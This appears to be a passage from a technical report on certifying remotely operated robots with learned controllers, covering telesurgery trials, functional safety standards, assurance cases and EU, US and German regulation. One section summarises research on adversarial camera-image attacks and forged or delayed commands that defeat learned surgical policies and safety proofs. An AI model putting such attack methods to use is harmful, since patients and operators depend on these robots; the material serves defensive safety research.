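Long-distance surgery has a much shorter record. HealthDay's *Telesurgery Feasible for Urological Robotic Operations* reports on the BMJ trial, which randomly assigned 72 patients to remote or local surgery. The probability of success differed by only 0.02 between the groups, and there was a 99% probability that remote surgery was non-inferior, according to the analysis. Medical Dialogues' *Telesurgery Matches Local Robotic Surgery Outcomes in Urological Procedures* reports no major system failures, but about 36 remote operations without such a failure rule out only failure rates above 8%. The surgeons were also highly experienced.

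Distance makes some failures in robotic surgery harder to handle. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergencies in robotic surgery, lists loss of communication between the console and the patient-side cart among the failures that may force a team to convert or end an operation. A surgeon 1,000 km away cannot walk over to the patient and has to rely on a colleague at the bedside, as in the Brazilian series. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (2026) supports remote surgery only with safeguards, and calls for a secure network with low latency.

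Vay's training data for remote driving are useful because they include the distance driven and so give an error rate. A filter could have caught the late braking for signs if it had known where the signs were. The Waymo school bus case is a single event, so it gives no error rate. A filter could have overruled the remote agent in that case, but only if the car's perception had recognised the extended stop sign. These judgements about what a filter could have done are also inferences.

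He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, mention hundreds of reported crashes in road tests of automated vehicles. A crash count alone doesn't show the cause, which could be an error by learned perception, a remote worker or another driver. He, Fan and colleagues also point out that dangerous events are so rare that most operating data contain little information about them.

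Very little field evidence exists about learned controllers in remotely operated robots. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that learned policies for surgical manipulation are not yet in clinical use. The two FDA analyses, which cover more than 17 million operations, therefore give no failure rate for these policies. They do show how often instruments, cables and power supplies fail, and a robot with a learned controller would have those parts too.

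### Altered camera images

Jin and colleagues tested the effects of tampering with the video that a learned policy relies on. A da Vinci research robot had to either remove a piece of foam from artificial flesh, to simulate cleaning a wound, or push a needle through an artificial wound. The team trained three types of policy on demonstrations, including π0, a predecessor of the VLA π0.5. The hypothetical attacker had inside knowledge of the policy and could alter the camera images, but not the joint readings or the commands.

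The table gives the success rates for attacks meant to disrupt the task. Each rate is the average of 30 trials, ten for each policy.

| Camera images | Foam removal | Suturing |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83% | 60% |
| Random noise added | 77% | 57% |
| Same calculated alteration in every image | 37% | 20% |
| Separate alteration calculated for each image | 0% | 0% |
| Alteration resembling a change in lighting | 0% | 0% |

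Other attacks tried to push the arm in a chosen direction. Across both kinds of attack, average task success fell from 72% to 11%. The arm didn't always move as the attacker intended, but small deviations could accumulate over many steps. In suturing, such errors led to misplaced stitches and snapped needles.

A supervising surgeon might not notice an attack in time. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of the foam task and pressed a key when they saw anything abnormal. Their mean delay ranged from 1.8 to 6.3 s, depending on the attack, and by then the gripper was 12 to 43 mm off its normal path. A surgeon might be better at spotting a bad movement, but the students knew to look for one. With a delay of 1.8 s and a latency of 200 ms, the example instrument would need 42 mm to stop safely from full speed.

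Jin and colleagues tried two defences, which gave limited protection. Compressing the images raised the policy's success rate under the fixed alteration from 60% to 80%, but had no effect against the attack that resembled a change in lighting. Training the policy on altered images reduced its success rate when it was not under attack from 90% to 30%. These tests used one policy and one task, with ten trials per condition.

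The attacks are less likely because they require inside knowledge of the model, though developers increasingly publish their models. Alterations that resemble lighting changes, designed against one policy, also disrupted a different policy trained on the same task, so an attacker may not need the exact model. The alterations worked much less well on a different task.

### Proof assumptions that an attacker can break

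The experiment by Jin and colleagues violates the assumption that sensor data are correct. The effect on a safety filter depends on the filter's inputs. A filter that uses joint positions and a boundary fixed before the operation would be unaffected by these attacks, because the joint readings remained correct. A filter that gets its distances from the same endoscope images could fail along with the policy. FEARL's certificate would still hold if the model were misled, but not if the laser readings were false.

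Signing sensor readings, as in certified control, would reveal changes made to an image after the camera signed it, but not a misleading scene in front of the camera. Running the policy on the robot would also help, because the camera images would no longer have to cross the network.

Jin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers intercepted a surgeon's commands through a teleoperation protocol that lacked authentication. The virtual-wall proof would still hold if commands were forged, but a forged command could make the robot cut the wrong tissue inside the walls. The held-stop rule uses the signal that the robot receives, so a forged message that the surgeon had released the stop would defeat it.

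**Bounded delay.** An attacker who jams or delays the link can exceed any latency bound measured under normal conditions. Braking from the operator's side then fails, and so does a passivity argument that assumes a constant delay. Braking on the robot still works, provided that stopping is safe. Stopping safely is a particular problem for four-legged robots, which have to keep balancing. Sabouri estimates that corrupted sensor data can destabilise one in less than 50 ms, whereas a wheeled robot can tolerate such data for more than 500 ms. A 50 kg robot moving at 3 m/s carries about as much energy as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 m.

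Sabouri's survey draws on 130 publications, but classes only 15 sources as direct, peer-reviewed evidence from four-legged robots. Much of the rest comes from cars, drones and industrial robots. Protections for the communication link are already in use, while most defences for perception and for the operator's interface are still experimental. The survey also describes Unitree robots that stayed permanently connected to the manufacturer's servers, which could have allowed access without the operator's knowledge. Encrypting the link between operator and robot would not prevent such access.

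Attacks also undermine statistical evidence. Random noise barely affected the surgical policies, but deliberately chosen changes that were about as visible stopped them completely. Trials with random disturbances therefore can't estimate the failure rate under attack. Failures also may not be independent. Sabouri cites credentials shared across a fleet and a flaw that could spread between robots over Bluetooth. Either could make a hundred robots fail together. He and his colleagues don't cover security in their probabilistic approach, but they suggest treating people who try to defeat a safeguard as a worst case within stated limits. For a remote robot, those limits would have to specify which messages, sensors and computers an attacker can control.

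## What certifiers and regulators accept as evidence

Certifiers have to decide whether a robot is safe enough before there are field records of its learned controller, mostly using rules that predate learned components. The most important of these come from functional safety, the engineering of protective functions that have to work when something else has gone wrong.

### From a hazard to a failure rate

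Engineers working on a remotely operated factory arm start with a hazard analysis, which might identify the risk that the arm hits a maintenance worker the operator can't see. They then require the arm to stop if anyone crosses the light curtain at the entrance. Finally, they decide how reliable this safety function has to be.

ISO 13849, the main standard for safety-related control systems in machinery, sets the performance level (PL) a safety function must meet based on how serious an injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. If the injury would be serious but workers seldom enter and could step aside, the function needs PL c. If they couldn't step aside, it needs PL d, and if they also entered often, PL e. Remote operation may raise the required level, because a remote operator can't shout a warning as one in the same room could.

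IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) and assigns each a range of dangerous failures per hour.

| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | PL a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | – |

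The SIL figures apply to functions that work continuously or that the machine needs more than once a year. For functions needed less often, IEC 61508 instead limits the probability of failure on each demand. Commercial aviation has stricter limits than most machinery. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives aviation's definition of "extremely improbable" as about one failure in a billion flight hours.

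A failure counts as dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to protect people. A fault that stops the arm unnecessarily counts as safe. This makes sense in a factory, but not when the arm has a needle partway through tissue.

An uncertified communication network can carry a certified safety function. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes how this works in PROFIsafe, a protocol for signals up to SIL 3 that also runs over wireless networks. PROFIsafe numbers the messages, sets a time limit and adds a checksum, so the receiver can detect lost, late or corrupted messages. The robot can then stop, as in the lost-command rule, but the protocol does not make the stop itself safe. Stopping safely is an open problem for legged robots, because most research has aimed to keep them upright or soften their falls rather than to certify a stop on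 command.

### Hardware wears out, trained models don't

Failure rates suit components that break at random. Suppose a switch that stops the arm fails dangerously twice in a million hours, a rate in the range of PL c. The manufacturer can measure this rate by testing many identical switches. If engineers add a second switch and test both once a year, the arm loses its protection only when one switch fails while the other is already broken. With a failure rate of λ per switch and a test interval of $T$, the combined rate is about

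$$\lambda^2 T = (2 \times 10^{-6})^2 \times 8760 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-8} \text{ per hour},$$

which is in the range of PL e. The calculation assumes that the switches fail independently. If 5% of failures affect both at once, for instance because of damp, the rate rises to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ and falls back into the range of PL d.

A second copy of a trained network adds no such protection, because both copies make the same mistake on the same image. Functional safety engineers call this a systematic failure. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), an unchanged adoption of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines it as a failure with a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacture or use can remove. If a depth network misjudges distance whenever blood covers the tissue, its failure rate depends on how often that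 happens, which differs between hospitals and operations.

Ordinary software also fails systematically, so IEC 61508 sets no failure rate for it. It instead recommends development methods that get stricter at each level. The standard recommends formal proof from SIL 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 4, so the proofs described earlier have an established place in certification. But these methods are meant for programs written to meet a specification, whereas a trained model gets its behaviour from data. At SIL 2 and above, the standard also advises against using AI to correct faults.

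Adding a monitor around the network is one way to fit the network into the existing scheme. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes this for cars, where the standard ISO 26262 calls for independent safety mechanisms. The monitor detects failures of the AI component and puts the car into a safe state. The credit it receives depends on its diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures it detects. ISO 13849 classes coverage of 60 to 90% as low, 90 to 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high.

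The traffic tests of Hoxha and colleagues give an idea of what image-based monitors might achieve. If violations count as the failures to be detected, their two monitors had coverage of 68% and just under 90% for one safety quantity, both in the low range, and 98% and 99.7% for another.

### AI inside a safety function

Technical reports like TR 5469 give advice but set no requirements. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the report, mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. The report proposes classifying systems by how they use AI and how well engineers can show that the AI has the necessary properties. The examples in the last column are inferences.

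| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a remotely operated robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, can make decisions | Depth network that determines when to brake |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, can't make decisions | Network that diagnoses a dirty lens |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development | Language model that drafts STL formulas |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | VLA whose errors make the safety filter act more often |
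| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Speech recognition for the operator's notes |

The second part of the classification has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing standards. For Class II, they need additional methods, such as further verification, but these methods exist. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. Parts of the same component can belong to different classes. For example, the C++ library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely Class II or III.

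TR 5469 offers no way to use Class III technology at levels A to C. It allows any class at level D, because the AI there can't affect the safety function. Corsi and colleagues' safety module would be at level A1 and is arguably small enough for Class II. A whole VLA is probably Class III, so a robot could use one only at level D.

Putting a filter after the VLA doesn't automatically place the VLA at level D. The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous command in 10,000. If the VLA issues one dangerous command per hour, one gets through every 10,000 hours on average. That rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, is too high even for PL a. If the VLA issues one every 1,000 hours, the rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. An engineer could argue for level D if the filter handles constant dangerous commands as reliably as occasional ones. The braking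 proof supports that argument for the filter's calculation, but not for its perception.

TR 5469 also requires training to be complete before the robot goes into service at levels A to C. Only level D allows the AI to keep learning during use. Continued learning moves the robot's behaviour away from what engineers tested. The self-adjusting limits in *Conformalized Teleoperation* could fall under this restriction if a safety function relied on them.

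A successor that will set requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says existing general standards don't fully cover safety-critical AI, which makes such AI difficult for industries to adopt. Part 1 will contain the requirements, which engineers are to use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Part 3, a collection of examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC entry *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

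An older report from ISO (2021) explains how to include machine learning in the risk assessment of a machine. It covers only AI designed to act within specific limits.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, describes how to use the Simplex design in an aircraft. Simpler components surround a complex function: one that manages the inputs, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Engineers develop these components to the level of assurance the hazard demands, but the complex function may fall short of it. The standard is a recommended practice, so an aviation authority still decides whether to accept it for a particular aircraft.

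Hobbs and colleagues regard run-time assurance as a near-term route to certification for autonomous controllers. Its main practical advantage is that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. One reason, shown by the calculation above, is that a worse controller gives an imperfect filter more chances to fail.

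In their leading example, the main controller is a human. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A remotely operated robot that loses its communication link is in much the same position, because its operator can no longer control it.

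Remote robots often lack the fixed surroundings that let the ground-collision system rely on stored terrain data. A surgical robot can likewise use a boundary set before the operation, but only while the tissue stays in place. Slagel and colleagues, whose proof covers designs of this type, state that they don't address the many difficulties of deploying run-time assurance in industrial systems.

### An assurance case for the instrument

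No single standard covers all the evidence about a robot with learned components. Developers can bring this evidence together in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, is built around an assurance case. The developer writes the case, and an independent assessor looks for gaps in it. UL 4600 lists many hazards and pitfalls that the case has to address, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or a maximum failure rate. It mainly covers products that operate without human supervision, so the case for a remotely operated robot also needs claims about its operator and communication link.

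For the example instrument, the top claim could be that in one stated type of operation, the tip always stays at least 1 mm from the vessel wall, whatever commands come from the surgeon, the link or a VLA. Software on the robot determines when to brake. The depth estimate may be up to 0.7 mm too high, so braking must begin at a measured distance of 2.9 mm.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Repeat after a change of |
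|---|---|---|
| A 1 mm gap protects the vessel | Hazard analysis and tissue tests | Operation or instrument |
| Braking at the calculated point preserves the gap | Machine-checked proof | Control design |
| The code follows the proved design and reacts within 10 ms | Code verification and timing analysis | Robot software or processor |
| The brake delivers at least 200 mm/s² | Tests of new and worn brakes | Motor or instrument |
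| The measured distance is at most 0.7 mm too high | 99 runs with a reference measurement | Depth network, camera or hospital |
| Standing still does no greater harm | Surgical review and tests in moving tissue | Operation |

The surgeon, the VLA and the communication link don't appear in the table, so the hospital could replace any of them without affecting this argument. However, the case covers only one hazard. Cutting the wrong tissue on the permitted side of the boundary would need a separate claim, which would depend on the surgeon, the VLA and the link.

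An assessor would also notice that the case still needs a subclaim about how fast the vessel wall can move.

The measured distance is the weakest link. The conformal bound may fail in one operation out of 20. For operations lasting two hours, that is 0.025 failures per hour, or 25,000 times the upper limit of PL d. The tip crosses the limit only if it is also braking near the wall when the bound fails, but nobody has evidence of how much rarer that combination is.

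A second distance estimate would help. The robot could calculate one from its joint positions and a boundary in a preoperative scan, then act on the shorter of the two distances. If each source failed independently in 5% of operations, both would fail in 0.25%. That is still far outside the range of PL d, and the sources may not be independent, because bleeding that obscures the camera image can also move the vessel from its scanned position.

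UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during use that can reveal a false claim in the safety case. For the instrument, one could be the share of operations in which a later check finds a distance error above 0.7 mm. If that share exceeded 5%, the developer would have to revise the safety case even if no patient had been harmed.

### Surgery

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a manufacturer may sell a surgical robot. Manufacturers commonly apply through the 510(k) route, showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The evidence can include bench tests, software documentation, usability studies and sometimes clinical data. Manufacturers can also show that the robot meets IEC 80601-2-77, a 2019 standard for the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. A robot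 that sutured by itself might have no equivalent on the market, in which case its manufacturer would need to use a different route and provide more evidence about the robot itself.

Under medical regulation, manufacturers estimate the risks, reduce them and weigh what remains against the benefit to patients. There is no counterpart to the table of failure rates. The assurance case above could therefore succeed in surgery despite its weak distance claim, if the surgeon can still see the vessel and the evidence shows a net benefit. The robot would be harder to justify for an operation that surgeons already perform safely without it.

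A software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, American law has allowed an exception for changes that the FDA has approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
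- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA published its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

For the depth network, such a plan might allow retraining on images from new hospitals. The protocol could require 99 fresh reference runs and forbid release if the new error bound exceeded 0.7 mm. As with repeated trials, the plan should also limit how many candidate networks the manufacturer may test. The plan couldn't allow an instrument that assists the surgeon to start suturing alone, because the changed device has to keep its intended use.

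Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, a notified body makes the decision. This is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products, and it reviews the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation. The manufacturer must report planned substantial changes, and the notified body decides whether they need further assessment.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, human oversight and accuracy. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. Under a provision similar to the American plans, changes to a system that keeps learning after its release don't count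 as a substantial modification if the provider specified them in the original assessment. The Act therefore provides for learning during use, while TR 5469 would exclude it from safety functions.

### Industrial robots

In Europe, the manufacturer of an industrial robot can usually declare conformity without an outside assessor. Most manufacturers turn to ISO 10218 for guidance. Its 2011 edition required Performance Level (PL) d by default for safety functions. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition sets different requirements for two classes of robot. It also adds communication requirements, with countermeasures against corrupted, delayed or masked messages. For safety settings in software, it calls for checks such as checksums and identifiers. A checksum could confirm that a robot is running the approved neural network, but it would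 not show whether that network controls the robot well.

The standard doesn't cover every remotely operated arm. The 2011 edition listed teleoperated manipulators among the robots outside its scope, although engineers could still apply its principles to them. Where no standard applies, the manufacturer must show directly that the machine meets the legal requirements.

Those requirements change on 20 January 2027, when the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive. The regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as such systems inside a machine if they perform a safety function. A VLA that only moves the arm doesn't trigger this rule as long as a separate, conventional function provides the protection, so manufacturers have a strong reason to keep the VLA separate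 from the safety function.

The rule is less clear for a network that stops learning before delivery, because its behaviour came from machine learning but no longer evolves. A narrow reading would exempt most networks in this field, even though their errors are just as hard to predict. A broad reading would require an outside assessment of every learned safety component.

The regulation also requires that self-evolving control systems keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and that the machine can always be corrected. The manufacturer must make it possible to record safety-related decisions and log safety software versions. The decision records must be kept for one year and the version log for five. The rule most relevant to remote operation is that a failure of a wireless connection must not create a hazardous situation.

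A software update can count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, requiring new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A factory that retrains a VLA on its own recordings could therefore become legally responsible for the robot. A safety function that stays effective whatever the VLA does would make this less likely.

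### Remote driving

Germany's transport ministry, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr (2025), issued detailed rules for cars that a person drives remotely. The *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* reports that the ordinance will let a Berlin car-sharing service deliver cars to customers' doors.

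The Federal Motor Transport Authority must issue a permit for each vehicle, and a state authority must approve the area in which it may drive. The evidence includes a safety concept based on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a sensor with too short a range. The technical annex requires the probability of failure of critical components to be as low as possible, but it sets no maximum failure rate.

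The annex is more specific about latency. The delay from camera to screen plus the delay from the controls to the car may total at most 0.2 s without further measures. Above that, the operator has to slow down until the car covers no more ground during the delay than it would have in 0.2 s at the original speed:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v \times \frac{0.2\text{ s}}{\text{latency}}.$$

At 80 km/h, the maximum for remote driving, a latency of 250 ms reduces the permitted speed to 64 km/h. The 380 ms that Motional reported in America would reduce it to 42 km/h. If the delay persists, the system repeats the calculation from the new speed. Read literally, this would reduce the permitted speed from 64 to 51 and then 41 km/h, until the car was barely moving. The rule keeps the term $v\tau$ of the stopping condition constant while the braking distance shrinks. The rule relies on the operator to slow down,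 whereas a filter on the car could enforce the limit.

If the link fails, the car itself must detect this and stop in as safe a place as possible without endangering other traffic. This fallback must be functionally separate from the emergency brake, which every remotely driven car must have. Other rules treat the operator as part of the system. The control station must monitor the operator's attention, and if the operator ignores a warning, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. An operator may drive only one vehicle at a time and must be in Germany, which excludes the long international links that Waymo uses for advice.

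These requirements correspond closely to an assurance case for the link and the operator, but they cover learned components much less. A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles, but the ordinance's safety concept doesn't have to follow it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 usually covers the AI model, while ISO 26262 still covers ordinary components, even those that only prepare the model's data.

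The rule on updates is stricter than in the other two sectors. The vehicle's keeper must report any change to the remote-driving system, which includes the car, and may not use the car remotely on public roads until the authority consents. If the keeper changes the system without permission, the authority must revoke the permit. A firm that updated its perception network every month would therefore need consent every month. The keeper must also train the operators after technical changes, which is sensible given how much a filter can alter their behaviour, and fund an independent study of the effects on traffic and operators, with a final report after three years.

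Switzerland's *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (Schweizerischer Bundesrat, 2024), in force since 1 March 2025, sets the conditions for approving and using vehicles with an automation system. It also permits driverless vehicles on approved routes, monitored by an operator in a control centre. Because the operator supervises rather than steers, approval depends more on evidence about the vehicle's own software. A firm with a German permit for direct remote driving would have answered many questions about latency and screens, but few about how the car drives itself.

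### Learned components inside or outside the safety function

A safety function is easier to defend today if it contains no learned components. Certifiers know how to assess a light curtain, a brake and a few hundred lines of code. The vision-language-action (VLA) model can then change without invalidating the safety argument, and nobody has to estimate how often it will misread an image. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that if he had to defend AI in a safety function now, people would ask why he had taken the risk.

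But he also thinks he might one day have to explain why he didn't use AI that would have prevented an accident. Some people think this will never happen, while others believe it already has for applications simpler than self-driving cars.

The dispute is largely about sensing. A light curtain can detect a worker at a gate, but no equally simple sensor can find a blood vessel through surgical smoke or distinguish a child from a plastic bag. If engineers exclude learned perception from such tasks, the robot may have no safety function against the hazard, leaving only an operator watching a delayed image to prevent harm.

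Authorities accept learned perception in a protective role on road vehicles. Many camera-based emergency brakes use neural networks to recognise cars and pedestrians. Authorities approve these brakes under UN rules that combine track tests with a review of the manufacturer's safety documentation. Germany requires an emergency brake on every remotely driven car, so a learned component may already be part of a mandatory safeguard. The track tests cover few situations and would be weak evidence if the brake were the car's only protection. They are more acceptable for a system that backs up a driver, who can still brake if it misses a pedestrian.

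TR 5469 makes a similar distinction. It allows AI at level C if the AI clearly provides additional protection and its failure isn't critical to the acceptable level of risk. A learned detector that warns a surgeon about a nearby vessel could qualify, as long as neither the safety argument nor the surgeon comes to depend on it. If the link fails and a VLA takes over, no surgeon is watching, so the detector becomes the patient's main protection and moves to level A1. An error bound that fails in one operation out of 20 is then no longer good enough.
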